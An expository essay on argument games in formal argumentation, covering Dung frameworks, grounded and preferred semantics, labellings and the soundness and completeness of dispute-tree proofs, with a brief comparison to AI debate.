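# Dispute Trees and Argument Games as Proof Procedures, and How Far They Anticipate AI Debate

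## Arguments, attacks and what a dispute has to prove

An argument game is a two-player procedure for testing whether an argument can be defended against counterarguments. The proponent (PRO) puts an argument forward, the opponent (OPP) answers with a counterargument, PRO answers that, and so on until one player has no move left. Designers choose the rules for legal moves so that PRO can force a win exactly when the argument meets some formal standard of acceptance. A full record of how PRO would win, whatever OPP tried, therefore proves that the argument meets the standard.

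The games belong to formal argumentation, a field between logic and artificial intelligence that deals with conclusions people may have to take back. A theorem of classical logic stays a theorem however many premises one adds, but most ordinary conclusions hold only until someone brings a good counterargument. They may hold again once someone refutes the counterargument. Defining what counts as refuting an argument is harder than it looks when arguments attack each other in long chains and circles, and logicians have given several conflicting answers.

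In AI debate, a supervision method proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. Its designers hope that one line of argument between strong debaters can replace a tree of arguments too large for anyone to inspect. This invites comparison with argument games, for which there are exact theorems about when part of such a tree is enough.

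### Frameworks and admissible sets

Nearly all work on argument games rests on a definition by Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist then at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), Dung defined an *argumentation framework* as a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. An argument here has no premises, conclusion or strength, only attacks that it makes or receives. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), a paper on debate between language models, concludes from this that an argument's acceptability depends on whether it survives attacks, not on whether it is true in itself.

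Dung's first example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that the second's government is blocking negotiations because it refuses to recognise the first's government. The second makes the same charge in return. The two arguments attack each other, so neither speaker can claim victory. Then the first speaker adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the second speaker has no reply, the first has won. Dung took as his motto the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", and set out to define precisely what having the last word means.

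He defined a set of arguments as *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. An argument x is *acceptable with respect to* a set S if, for each argument y that attacks x, some member of S attacks y. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and each of its members is acceptable with respect to it. Someone could hold an admissible set as a position without contradiction and defend it against every attack in the framework using only the arguments in the set.

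A framework of eight arguments, a to h, is large enough to show how these definitions behave:

- a and b attack each other, and both attack c
- c attacks d
- e attacks f and h
- f attacks g and h

The framework has two halves, with no attacks between them. In the left half, a and b have the same structure as the Nixon diamond, a well-known example in the field: Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. The right half contains e, the only unattacked argument in the framework.

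The set {d} is not admissible, because c attacks d and d does not attack c. Adding a fixes this, because a attacks c and also attacks its own attacker, b. So {a, d} is admissible, and by the same reasoning so is {b, d}. The argument g can only be defended by including e, which attacks g's attacker f, and {e, g} is admissible. No set can defend h, because both e and f attack it and nothing attacks e. No admissible set contains c either. Its attackers are a and b, only b attacks a, and only a attacks b, so defending c would require accepting both a and b, which attack each other as well as c.

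The left half has five admissible sets (the empty set, {a}, {b}, {a, d} and {b, d}) and the right half has three (the empty set, {e} and {e, g}). Any set from the left can be combined with any set from the right, which makes fifteen in all. The empty set is one of them because it contains no arguments to defend. Admissibility by itself is therefore a lax standard, and the semantics that Dung built on it differ in which admissible sets they select.

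### The grounded and the preferred extensions

The cautious choice is to accept only what the unattacked arguments force one to accept. Dung expressed this with a function F that takes a set S of arguments and returns every argument acceptable with respect to S:

F(S) = {x : x is acceptable with respect to S}

The *grounded extension* is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, one can compute it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. The empty set cannot counter any attack, so only an argument without attackers is acceptable, and F(∅) = {e}. Once e is accepted, g becomes acceptable because e attacks its only attacker, so F({e}) = {e, g}. Applying F again gives F({e, g}) = {e, g}, so the grounded extension is {e, g}. It excludes a, b, c and d because the left half of the framework has no unattacked argument to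 start from.

The bolder choice is to accept as much as one can defend. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Of the fifteen admissible sets in the example, only {a, d, e, g} and {b, d, e, g} are preferred extensions. They differ only in whether they accept a or b. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension.

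Dung also proved that every admissible set is a subset of some preferred extension. Finding one admissible set that contains an argument is therefore enough to show that the argument belongs to a preferred extension. For d, the set {a, d} is enough, and there is no need to consider e or g.

When there are several extensions, an argument can be accepted in two senses. It is *credulously accepted* if it belongs to at least one extension and *sceptically accepted* if it belongs to every extension. The two senses coincide under grounded semantics, which has only one extension. Under preferred semantics, a and b are accepted only credulously, while d, e and g are accepted in both senses.

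Argument d belongs to both preferred extensions but not to the grounded one, which illustrates Dung's remark that the intersection of the preferred extensions need not coincide with the grounded extension. The standards therefore differ on whether d should be accepted. A reason to accept it is that c is defeated whichever of a and b is right. A reason not to is that the conflict between a and b is unresolved, so neither has been established as a defender of d. The intersection {d, e, g} is not even admissible, because nothing in it attacks c. Showing that d belongs to every preferred extension requires defending it with a in one extension and with b in the other, which is why sceptical acceptance needs a different sort of game.

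### In, out and undecided

One can reach the same results by labelling arguments one at a time, an approach that goes back to the philosopher John Pollock. A *labelling* gives each argument exactly one of the labels in, out and undecided. Modgil and Caminada (2009), in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, a survey chapter on which much of what follows relies, give the rules:

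- An argument is rightly in when all its attackers are out.
- An argument is rightly out when at least one of its attackers is in.
- An argument is rightly undecided when neither of these holds, so that no attacker is in and at least one attacker is undecided.

A third label is needed when, for example, a framework's only argument attacks itself. If that argument is in, it has an attacker that is in, so it should be out. If it is out, all its attackers are out, so it should be in.

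In the example, nothing attacks e, so all its attackers are trivially out and e is in. That puts f and h out. With f out, all of g's attackers are out, so g is in. The rules allow exactly three labellings, which differ only in the left half. In the first, a and d are in and b and c are out. In the second, b and d are in and a and c are out. In the third, a, b, c and d are all undecided. The third has the smallest set of in arguments and corresponds to the grounded extension. The other two have in sets that cannot grow any further and correspond to the preferred extensions. Modgil and Caminada call a labelling that obeys all three rules "complete", which is unrelated to the completeness of a game.

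| Argument | Attackers | Grounded label | Label with {a, d, e, g} | Label with {b, d, e, g} | In some preferred extension | In every preferred extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | undecided | in | out | yes | no |
| b | a | undecided | out | in | yes | no |
| c | a, b | undecided | out | out | no | no |
| d | c | undecided | in | in | yes | yes |
| e | none | in | in | in | yes | yes |
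| f | e | out | out | out | no | no |
| g | f | in | in | in | yes | yes |
| h | e, f | out | out | out | no | no |

Modgil and Caminada report from their teaching that newcomers tend to find labellings easier than extensions. Labellings also carry more information, because an extension lists only the accepted arguments and does not separate rejected arguments from undecided ones. For example, the grounded extension {e, g} omits both c and h, while the grounded labelling shows that h is out and c is undecided.

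### Disputes and the dispute tree

Extensions and labellings determine which arguments are acceptable, but someone who doubts a particular argument also needs to see why it is acceptable. Computing the whole grounded extension is a clumsy way to show them. In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada gives the example of a medical system that has recommended a drug to a doctor. If the doctor asks why, the system should probably not answer "because the argument is in the minimal fixpoint of monotonic function F". The doctor would rather raise an objection, such as that the patient is diabetic and the drug could have side effects, and see whether the system can answer it, for instance by citing recent studies that found those effects relatively minor. An argument game formalises this kind of exchange.

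PRO opens with the argument under test. OPP replies with an argument that attacks it, PRO replies with an attacker of OPP's argument, and so on. A sequence in which each move after the first attacks the one before it is a *dispute*. A player wins the dispute by making a move that the other player cannot answer. In a dispute about g, PRO opens with g, OPP replies with f, PRO replies with e, and OPP has no reply, so PRO wins. This dispute can be written as g – f – e, with PRO's moves in the odd positions.

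A game usually contains more than one dispute, because players may *backtrack*. A player who has run out of replies can return to one of the other player's earlier moves and attack it with a different argument, which opens a new dispute. In a game about d, PRO might answer c with a and, if that line failed, answer c with b instead. OPP can also go back and try another attacker.

All the disputes that could arise from a given argument form its *dispute tree*. The argument under test is the root, and below each argument in the tree stand all its attackers. The levels belong to PRO and OPP alternately. For h the tree is small:

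```
h (PRO)
├── e (OPP)
└── f (OPP)
    └── e (PRO)
```

The same argument can occur at several places in the tree and on either side, as e does here. A finite framework can also have infinite trees. In the example, the trees of e, f, g and h are finite, but those of a, b, c and d are infinite because a and b attack each other endlessly. The tree of d has exactly two disputes, both infinite: d – c – a – b – a – b – … and d – c – b – a – b – a – …

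A *legal-move rule* is a function that takes the dispute so far and returns the set of arguments the next player may move. Applying it throughout the tree removes some branches and shortens others, and the game is played on the tree that remains. Different rules yield different standards of acceptance. Broadly, a ban on PRO repeating its own arguments corresponds to the grounded extension, and a ban on OPP repeating its own corresponds to the preferred extensions. Any such rule needs a justification, because pruning the wrong attack would let PRO win when it shouldn't.

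Modgil and Caminada caution against programming the procedure as a conversation between two players, except for teaching. A recursive search through the tree produces the same result.

### Every attack, and one good answer to each

OPP may try every attacker of every argument that PRO moves, so PRO must be ready for all of them, but PRO needs only one reply that works against each. This matches the labelling, in which an argument is in only if *all* its attackers are out, and an attacker is out as soon as *one* argument against it is in.

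The notion of a winning strategy puts this in exact form. In Modgil and Caminada's definition, a *winning strategy* for x is a part of the dispute tree that starts from x and meets two conditions:

1. It contains at least one dispute and only finitely many, each of them is finite, and each ends with a move by PRO.
2. Wherever PRO has moved an argument in one of these disputes, every attacker that OPP could legally move at that point appears as the next move in some dispute of the strategy.

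A winning strategy branches wherever OPP has a choice of moves, but it needs only one move at each of PRO's turns. For g, the single dispute g – f – e is a winning strategy because f is the only attacker of g and nothing attacks e.

PRO can win a dispute about h even though h is out in every labelling of the example and belongs to no admissible set. Suppose PRO moves h, OPP attacks it with f, and PRO replies with e, which OPP cannot answer. PRO has won the dispute h – f – e by the rules, but only because OPP chose badly. OPP could have attacked h with e instead of f, and PRO would have had no reply. The dispute h – f – e meets the first condition on a winning strategy but fails the second, because it does not include e's attack on h.

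Worse, PRO wins this dispute with e, which attacks h, the very argument PRO is defending, so the set {e, h} is not conflict-free. For this reason the theorems about argument games also require that the arguments PRO moves anywhere in the strategy do not attack one another. Sometimes the rules of play guarantee this, but otherwise a separate check is necessary. The argument c shows why the check must cover the whole strategy. PRO would have to answer a with b in one dispute and b with a in another, and could not hold both answers at once because a and b attack each other.

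How much a single won dispute proves therefore depends on how well OPP chooses its attacks. If OPP always picked the most damaging attacker, one dispute would settle the matter, because PRO could survive it only if it could answer every other attack too. A winning strategy removes the need to trust OPP, because it lists the attacks and anyone can check that none is missing.

### Soundness and completeness

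A game is *sound* for a given standard of acceptance if PRO has a winning strategy only for arguments that meet the standard. It is *complete* if PRO has a winning strategy for every argument that meets it. Caminada combines the two by requiring that PRO be able to win the discussion exactly when the argument is justified under the chosen semantics. In the medical case, the system would be able to defend any argument it correctly reports as justified against every objection the framework allows.

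It is easy to invent games that are unsound or incomplete. Suppose PRO had to win only a single dispute. PRO could then "prove" h whenever OPP opened with f, so the game would be unsound. Or suppose PRO could reply only with arguments that have no attackers. PRO would still win for g and would never win for an argument that belongs to no preferred extension, so the game is a sound test for membership of a preferred extension. But it is incomplete, because PRO would now lose for d. The possible replies to c are a and b, and each has an attacker.

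The theorems that Modgil and Caminada collect state soundness and completeness together. For a finite framework, there is a winning strategy for x under a given legal-move rule, with PRO's arguments conflict-free, if and only if x belongs to an extension of the corresponding kind. Soundness means that such a strategy implies membership in the extension, and completeness is the converse. Because the condition is exact, a machine can check it. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) expresses the existence of a grounded winning strategy as a formula in a logic about what players can bring about. A model checker, which is a program that tests such formulas against a model of a system, can then decide whether PRO has a winning strategy.

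All of this is relative to the framework. Soundness guarantees that PRO cannot win for an argument that the recorded attacks defeat, but not that the record is right. If we delete only e's attack on h from the example, f becomes the only attacker of h. The dispute h – f – e is then a winning strategy, so h joins the grounded extension and the game proves it without any fault in the rules. If the deleted attack was a good one, the framework is wrong, and no rule about legal moves can detect the error.

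### The dialogue logic of Lorenzen and Lorenz

The idea that a proof is a way of winning an argument is older than Dung's frameworks. Both Dung and Modgil and Caminada trace it to the dialogue logic of the German logicians Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz, which Lorenzen first proposed at a congress in Venice in 1958, according to the bibliography in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*. A proponent asserts a formula, and an opponent challenges it in ways that depend on its logical form. Against "A and B", the opponent picks one half and the proponent must assert it. The proponent may assert a simple statement p, one without logical words, only if the opponent has already done so. A formula is valid if the proponent has a winning strategy for it, not just a win in one dialogue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) has an example that closely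 matches h, in which the proponent asserts "p, and if p then p". If the opponent asks for the second half, the opponent must then grant p in order to challenge it, and the proponent repeats p and wins. If the opponent asks for the first half, the proponent loses at once, since nobody has yet granted p. The formula is therefore not valid, and the proponent wins only when the opponent plays poorly. The encyclopedia also gives a general reason why a single win cannot amount to validity: one can always decide who won a finite play, whereas no procedure decides validity in first-order logic. In dialogue logic the form of a sentence determines the possible attacks on it, whereas Dung's frameworks simply list the attacks. But in both traditions, changing the rules of play can change what the game proves while the attacks stay the same. In dialogue logic, relaxing two restrictions on when the proponent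 may defend turns a game for intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "p or not p" as a general law, into a game for classical logic, which does, without changing the rules for attacking "and", "or" and "not".

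## Proving an argument under grounded semantics

Of the standards covered here, grounded semantics is the hardest for an argument to meet, and its game has the simplest rules. Caminada calls it the Standard Grounded Game. A dispute goes as follows:

1. PRO opens with the argument under test.
2. OPP replies with any argument that attacks PRO's last move. OPP may repeat its own arguments and may also use PRO's.
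3. PRO replies with any argument that attacks OPP's last move, except one that PRO has already moved in this dispute.
4. The players alternate until the one whose turn it is has no legal move. That player loses the dispute.

Modgil and Caminada write this as a legal-move rule φ. Let D be the dispute so far, x the last argument in it, and PRO(D) the set of arguments PRO has moved in it. The legal moves are then

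- on OPP's turn: φ(D) = {y : y attacks x}
- on PRO's turn: φ(D) = {y : y attacks x and y ∉ PRO(D)}

The ban on repetition applies only within a single dispute. PRO may use an argument again in a different dispute, and sometimes has to, because one argument may be the only answer to several attacks.

### From rules of law to abstract arguments

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, two researchers in AI and law, published the game in 1997 as the proof theory of a logic for arguing with rules. In their system some rules take priority over others, and the players can argue about the priorities too. Prakken (1998) gives an example about a protected building in *Formalizing Practical Argumentation*, a set of lecture slides. PRO argues that a house is a monument and so may not be modified. OPP answers that the house needs restructuring and so may be modified. PRO replies that its own argument uses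 a protection rule and OPP's uses a town planning rule, and that protection rules take priority. OPP objects that the town planning rule is later, and that later rules take priority. PRO finally argues that the principle favouring protection is more specific than the one favouring later rules, and so takes priority over it.

In the slides, PRO must meet a stricter standard than OPP. OPP's argument has to *defeat* PRO's, which roughly means that its attack succeeds given the priorities. PRO's argument has to *strictly defeat* OPP's, which means defeating it without being defeated in return. In a Dung framework, every attack counts as a defeat, so PRO may not reply with an argument that OPP's argument attacks.

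Others extended the idea beyond this one logic. *Well-Founded Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* (Schweimeier and Schroeder, 2002) gave a general dialectical proof theory for several semantics, including Dung's and that of Prakken and Sartor. Modgil and Caminada's general version of the game is looser than the original because it drops the rules and priorities and makes strictness optional.

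### Why the ban falls on PRO

The grounded extension grows in stages, adding first e and then g in the running example. When an argument is added, arguments from earlier stages already attack all its attackers, so defending it never requires repeating the argument itself. If PRO can continue only by repeating an argument, PRO is using that argument in its own defence, which grounded semantics does not allow.

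Caminada explains the burden on PRO in terms of persuasion. An argument is in under the grounded labelling exactly when it is in under every labelling that obeys the rules for in, out and undecided. So PRO has to show that a reasonable person *must* accept the argument, not just that one *could*. A reasonable person can be undecided between a and b, and if PRO answers b with a twice, the second answer gives that person no new reason to accept a.

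Prakken (2025), in the course reader *Computational Argumentation*, points out that the ban on PRO repeating arguments makes no difference to which arguments PRO can prove. If OPP could reply to an argument the first time, it can give the same reply the second time, so repetition never helps PRO. Without the ban, the dispute a – b – a – b – … would go on forever, and PRO would still have no proof of a, since a winning strategy may contain only finite disputes.

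Both accounts are right. The ban turns an endless dispute into a finite one that PRO loses. Prakken's point holds as long as an endless dispute does not count as a win for PRO. If it did, as in the game Prakken uses for preferred semantics, dropping the ban would let PRO prove argument a.

The ban ensures that every dispute in a finite framework ends. With n arguments, PRO can make at most n moves, because each must be new, and OPP moves at most once after each of them. A dispute therefore has at most 2n moves, even if OPP repeats arguments.

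### The game on the running example

PRO proves g with the single dispute g – f – e, but loses the game for h as soon as OPP attacks it with e.

The argument d takes longer. OPP attacks it with c, and PRO can reply with either a or b:

```
d (PRO)
└── c (OPP)
    ├── a (PRO)
    │   └── b (OPP)    only a attacks b, and PRO has used a
    └── b (PRO)
        └── a (OPP)    only b attacks a, and PRO has used b
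```

These are the two infinite disputes about d from the full dispute tree, each now cut off after four moves. PRO loses both, so it has no winning strategy and d is not in the grounded extension. PRO loses because a and b attack each other. Either would be a good answer to c, but PRO can't establish either one without relying on that same argument.

A dispute about c shows why OPP must be allowed to repeat arguments. OPP attacks c with a, PRO answers with b, and OPP plays a again, since a attacks b as well as c. PRO has already used b and cannot repeat it, so PRO loses. If OPP could not play a twice, PRO would have won.

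The game tests only whether an argument is in, so PRO fails with both d, which is undecided, and h, which is out. To tell the two cases apart, one can play the game again for the attackers. PRO can prove e, which attacks h, so e is in and h is out. PRO cannot prove c, the only attacker of d, so d is undecided. In *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher build this distinction into the game by reversing the roles. Their first player tries to establish that the argument is defeated, and the second that it is accepted. If neither has a winning strategy, the game is a draw and the argument is undecided. In this version, h is a win for the first player and d is a draw.

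### Why the game gives the right answer

In a finite framework, PRO has a winning strategy for x exactly when x is in the grounded extension. Labellings give a short proof sketch of each direction.

**Soundness.** Suppose PRO has a winning strategy for x, and take any labelling that obeys the rules for in, out and undecided. Every dispute in the strategy ends with a PRO argument that OPP has no reply to. OPP may use any attacker, so this argument has no attackers and must be in. The OPP argument before it has an attacker that is in, so it must be out. The same reasoning works up the tree. An OPP argument is out because PRO's reply to it is in, and a PRO argument is in because the strategy contains all its attackers and they are all out. So x, at the top of the tree, is in. This holds for every labelling that obeys the rules, including the grounded one, so x is in the grounded extension.

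**Completeness.** Now suppose x is in under the grounded labelling. PRO needs a way of choosing replies that never leads to repetition. Caminada, in *Strong Admissibility Revisited*, defines a *min-max numbering* that provides one:

- An argument that is in gets 1 plus the highest number among its attackers, or simply 1 if it has none.
- An argument that is out gets 1 plus the lowest number among those of its attackers that are in.

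In the example, e gets 1, f and h get 2, and g gets 3. Under the grounded labelling, every argument that is in or out gets a finite number.

PRO answers each attack with the lowest-numbered attacker that is in. When PRO moves an argument, all its attackers are out and have lower numbers than it, and PRO's next reply has a lower number still. The numbers fall with every move (3, 2, 1 in the dispute about g), so PRO never has to repeat an argument. PRO eventually reaches an argument numbered 1, which has no attackers, and wins. Caminada recommends the same policy for the later Grounded Discussion Game, which avoids the exponential size that winning strategies can reach in the standard game.

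The numbering also shows that d depends on a circular defence. In the labelling that accepts a, d, e and g, a's number would have to be one more than b's, and b's one more than a's. No finite numbers satisfy this, so Caminada assigns ∞ to both. The defence of d depends on a, so c and d also get ∞.

Infinite frameworks complicate completeness. In his 1998 slides, Prakken claimed soundness in general, but completeness only where each argument has finitely many defeaters.

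A winning strategy need not cover the whole grounded extension. Caminada proves that the arguments PRO moves in it form a *strongly admissible* set, a notion from Baroni and Giacomin. A set is strongly admissible if each member is defended by a strongly admissible subset that does not contain that member. The set {e, g} qualifies, because {e} defends g, and e needs no defence. The set {a} is admissible but not strongly admissible, because a has no defender except itself. The set {a, d} fails for the same reason. The grounded extension is the largest strongly admissible set, but any strongly admissible set that contains x is enough to prove x. For instance, PRO can prove e by moving only e.

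### Two tighter rules for PRO

Modgil and Caminada describe two ways to restrict PRO further without touching OPP's moves. Both spare the players some pointless disputes.

The strictness rule from the original game is one of them. If OPP has just moved x, PRO may not reply with an argument that x attacks. Such a reply wastes a move, because OPP can repeat x, and PRO must then find another attacker of x, which PRO could have used in the first place. In a separate framework, q attacks p, both r and s attack q, and q attacks r. Under the basic rule, PRO can prove p by the long route p – q – r – q – s. With the strictness rule, r is not a legal reply to q, so only the direct proof p – q – s remains. In the running example, the rule shortens the dispute c – a – b – a to c – a.

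Even with the strictness rule, the game still needs the ban on repetition. Strictness stops PRO from alternating endlessly between a and b. But if four arguments form a circle and each attacks only the next, no two of them attack each other, so every reply satisfies the strictness rule and the players could go around the circle forever.

The other restriction bars PRO from moving an argument that attacks itself, or one that attacks or is attacked by an argument PRO has already moved in the dispute. In the dispute h – f – e, which PRO wins under the basic rule, PRO can no longer play e because e attacks h, so PRO loses even though OPP played badly. PRO has no winning strategy for h with or without the restriction, but with it a player discovers this whichever attacker OPP tries first.

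Neither restriction lets PRO prove anything new, since PRO only loses options and OPP keeps all of its own. The numbering shows that PRO doesn't lose any proofs either. Suppose PRO follows the policy above and answers x with y, the lowest-numbered attacker of x that is in. Then x's number is one higher than y's. If x attacked y, y would need a higher number than x, which is impossible. So x doesn't attack y, and the policy satisfies the strictness rule. It also satisfies the other restriction, because all of PRO's arguments come from the grounded extension, whose members don't attack each other.

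### Why PRO's arguments need no separate check

Modgil and Caminada first state the theorem with the usual condition that PRO's arguments be conflict-free across the whole strategy. The restriction on PRO's record cannot by itself guarantee this, because it only compares arguments within a single dispute. But they also state a theorem that the arguments PRO uses in a winning strategy are always conflict-free if the rules don't restrict OPP's moves, so the condition doesn't need to be checked in the basic game or either of the tighter versions.

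The reason is in the soundness argument, which shows that every PRO argument in the strategy is in and every OPP argument is out. Suppose PRO used both y and z, perhaps in different disputes, and y attacked z. Because OPP can use any attacker, y would also appear in the strategy as an OPP move against z. It would then be both in and out under the same labelling, which is impossible.

This reasoning fails at the first step if OPP's moves are restricted. When a dispute ends because OPP has run out of *permitted* attackers, PRO's last argument may still have attackers, so it need not be *in*. Games that restrict OPP must therefore ensure consistency in some other way.

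### Mistakes and the wrong verdicts they produce

The game is short enough to play by hand, and most of the errors below would arise from playing it that way. To show the effect of some of them, we need a ninth argument, k, whose only attackers are f and h. It belongs to the grounded extension because e attacks both, and its winning strategy consists of the disputes k – f – e and k – h – e.

| Mistake | What happens | Wrong verdict |
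|---|---|---|
| Stopping after one dispute that PRO won | OPP attacks h with f, and PRO wins h – f – e | h accepted, though it is out |
| Omitting an attacker | The user overlooks that b attacks a, and d – c – a looks like a win | d accepted, though it is undecided |
| Stopping after one dispute that PRO lost | PRO answers h with f instead of e, and loses k – h – f – e | k rejected, though it is in |
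| Applying PRO's ban across all disputes | PRO uses e against f and may not use it again against h | k rejected, though it is in |
| Banning repetition for OPP instead of PRO | PRO wins a – b – a and d – c – a – b – a, and also c – a – b and c – b – a | a, b, c and d accepted, though all are undecided |
| Banning repetition for both players | PRO still wins both disputes about c, but loses with a, b and d | c accepted, though it is undecided |
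| Treating a failed proof as a refutation | PRO loses both disputes about d | d taken to be out, though it is undecided |

The user accepts arguments that should have failed if OPP gets too few moves, and rejects arguments that should have passed if PRO gets too few. An omitted attacker is probably the easier error to miss, because the finished tree looks like a valid proof. In an example of Prakken's, PRO has a winning strategy in a framework of seven arguments. Prakken then adds three more arguments, one of which gives OPP an attack that PRO's tree leaves unanswered, so the tree is no longer a proof even though the rest of it is still sound.

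Banning OPP rather than PRO from repeating arguments is a different sort of mistake, since it comes close to a legitimate test. Prakken's 1998 slides already listed, as a research question, whether reversing the burden of proof would suit arguments that are merely defensible. In the example, the reversed ban gives the right answer on whether a, b and d each belong to some preferred extension, but the wrong answer for c, which belongs to none. Because OPP cannot repeat arguments, only a check for conflicts between PRO's two disputes would expose the error.

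## Proving that an argument belongs to some preferred extension

PRO loses the grounded game for d, although d belongs to both preferred extensions of the running example. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is a weaker requirement, because PRO only has to show that at least one preferred extension contains the argument. Since every admissible set is contained in some preferred extension, PRO can do this by finding an admissible set that contains the argument, such as {a, d} for d. Showing that *every* preferred extension contains d is harder, because PRO must show that d also belongs to extensions it has not constructed.

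Modgil and Caminada call a labelling *admissible* if it obeys the rules for in and out, even if it breaks the rule for undecided. PRO can therefore label an argument undecided without justification. For example, PRO can defend d by labelling a and d in, b and c out, and e, f, g and h undecided, even though nothing attacks e and it would have to be in under a complete labelling.

### Why the repetition ban moves to OPP

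The set {a, d} defends itself in a circle, because the only available answer to b's attack on a is a itself. Grounded semantics does not accept such a defence, but an admissible set only has to attack its attackers, and the defender may be the argument under attack. PRO must therefore be allowed to repeat its own arguments.

If OPP could also repeat itself, the players could trade a and b forever, so the rules have to stop one of them, and here it should be OPP. When OPP repeats b, PRO has already answered that objection and would only give the same answer again. Modgil and Caminada justify the ban by saying that PRO needs to meet its burden of proof for an argument only once. The conflict between a and b is a stalemate in both games, but OPP wins it in the grounded game and PRO wins it here.

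In the notation of the grounded game, with OPP(D) for the arguments OPP has moved in the dispute, the legal moves are

- on OPP's turn: φ(D) = {y : y attacks x and y ∉ OPP(D)}
- on PRO's turn: φ(D) = {y : y attacks x and y ∈ POSS(D)}

POSS(D) contains the arguments that neither attack themselves nor conflict with an argument in PRO(D). Any argument that PRO has already legally moved meets this condition, so PRO may use it again. The same restriction was optional in the grounded game, where it only saved time, but in this game some verdicts depend on it.

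### The credulous game on the running example

The complete tree for d under this rule has two disputes:

```
d (PRO)
└── c (OPP)
    ├── a (PRO)
    │   └── b (OPP)
    │       └── a (PRO)    only b attacks a, and OPP has used b
    └── b (PRO)
        └── a (OPP)
            └── b (PRO)    only a attacks b, and OPP has used a
```

The first four moves of each dispute are the same as in the grounded game. PRO had no legal move after d – c – a – b in that game because it could not repeat a, but here it can, and doing so leaves OPP with no legal move. PRO wins both disputes but needs only one of them, since c is the only attacker of d and one good answer to it is enough. The upper dispute yields the admissible set {a, d} and the lower one {b, d}.

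PRO cannot prove c. If OPP attacks it with a, PRO's only possible reply is b, but b attacks c, which PRO has already moved. So b is not in POSS(D), and PRO loses after two moves. The same happens if OPP attacks with b and PRO tries to reply with a. Banning OPP's repetition without the condition on PRO would have let PRO win c – a – b, which produced the wrong verdict on c in the last section.

For the other arguments the game gives the results below. Each entry is one dispute, with OPP choosing its best attack.

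| Argument | Grounded game | Credulous game |
|---|---|---|
| a | a – b, lost | a – b – a, won |
| b | b – a, lost | b – a – b, won |
| c | c – a – b – a, lost | c – a, lost |
| d | d – c – a – b, lost | d – c – a – b – a, won |
| e | e, won | e, won |
| f | f – e, lost | f – e, lost |
| g | g – f – e, won | g – f – e, won |
| h | h – e, lost | h – e, lost |

The games give different results only for a, b and d. PRO can prove both a and b, although nobody could accept both together. The two proofs don't conflict, because they concern different extensions. A credulous proof of a shows that one can reasonably accept a, and someone who accepts b instead need not be mistaken.

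### Why the rule works

Modgil and Caminada state the theorem that, in a finite framework, PRO has a winning strategy for x in which PRO's arguments are conflict-free if and only if x belongs to an admissible set, and hence to a preferred extension. They argue for it using admissible labellings, but admissible sets alone are enough to explain it.

Suppose PRO has such a strategy, and let S be the set of all arguments PRO moves in it. Take any argument y that attacks a member of S. If OPP can play y right after PRO moves that member, the strategy includes PRO's reply to y. Otherwise, OPP has already played y in the same dispute, and PRO replied to it then. Either way, some member of S attacks y. Since S is also conflict-free, it is admissible.

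Conversely, suppose x belongs to an admissible set S. PRO can answer every attack with a member of S, because S attacks all its attackers. Such a reply is always legal, since no member of S attacks itself or another member. OPP cannot repeat arguments and the framework is finite, so OPP eventually runs out of moves and PRO wins.

### Checking for conflicts across disputes

The soundness half of this proof assumes that S is conflict-free, but the legal-move rule doesn't guarantee it. POSS(D) compares a new argument only with PRO's earlier arguments in the same dispute, so PRO may use an incompatible argument in another dispute. This could not happen in a winning strategy for the grounded game, because OPP could use any attacker. Here OPP's moves are restricted, so conflict-freeness has to be checked separately.

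Modgil and Caminada show the danger with a separate framework, which has capital letters here to keep it apart from the running example:

- B and E attack A
- C attacks B, and F attacks E
- D attacks C, and G attacks F
- D and G attack each other

PRO wins two disputes about A. In A – B – C – D – G, PRO finishes with G, which only D attacks, and OPP has already used D. In A – E – F – G – D, PRO finishes with D, which only G attacks, and OPP has already used G. Neither dispute contains a conflict among PRO's arguments. The two disputes together cover both attackers of A, so they form a winning strategy.

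Yet A belongs to no admissible set. Any set that defends A must contain C and F, because only they attack B and E. The set also needs G to defend C and D to defend F, but G and D attack each other. PRO relied on G in one dispute and on D in the other, and OPP could not object because it was not allowed to repeat its arguments. In the grounded game, OPP would have played D again, and PRO would have had no reply to A – B – C – D – G – D.

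The remedy is to collect every argument PRO uses anywhere in the strategy, here A, C, D, F and G, and check for attacks among them. This is easy because the framework lists all the attacks. If the check finds one, this strategy is not a proof, but PRO may have another that avoids the conflict, so one has to try PRO's other replies before giving up on an argument. For A, PRO has no other replies, because B, C, D, E, F and G each have at most one attacker.

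### A shorter game and the explanation it loses

Cayrol, Doutre and Mengin (2003), in *On Decision Problems Related to the Preferred Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks*, proved that a game with stricter rules gives the same results. In Modgil and Caminada's account, OPP may not play any argument that PRO's arguments in the dispute already attack, and PRO may not repeat its own arguments.

The restriction on OPP removes only exchanges whose outcome is already known. Suppose PRO has moved x, and OPP attacks with some y that x attacks. PRO can reply with x, and under the earlier rule OPP could not use y again. The shorter game leaves out both moves. PRO then no longer needs to repeat arguments, because repeating x would help only against an argument that x attacks, and OPP can no longer play one.

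In the running example, the proof of d shrinks from five moves to three. After d – c – a, OPP cannot legally reply with b because a attacks b, so PRO wins.

The shorter game omits the part of the dispute in which PRO shows that a can withstand b. Someone who reads d – c – a learns that a answers c, but might reasonably wonder about b. Modgil and Caminada make this complaint, and remark that gains in efficiency often reduce explanatory power. A reader who has the framework and knows the legal-move rule can work out that OPP did not raise b because a attacks it. But a proof that requires this inference is less useful to a doctor who doubts a recommendation than one that states the objection and answers it.

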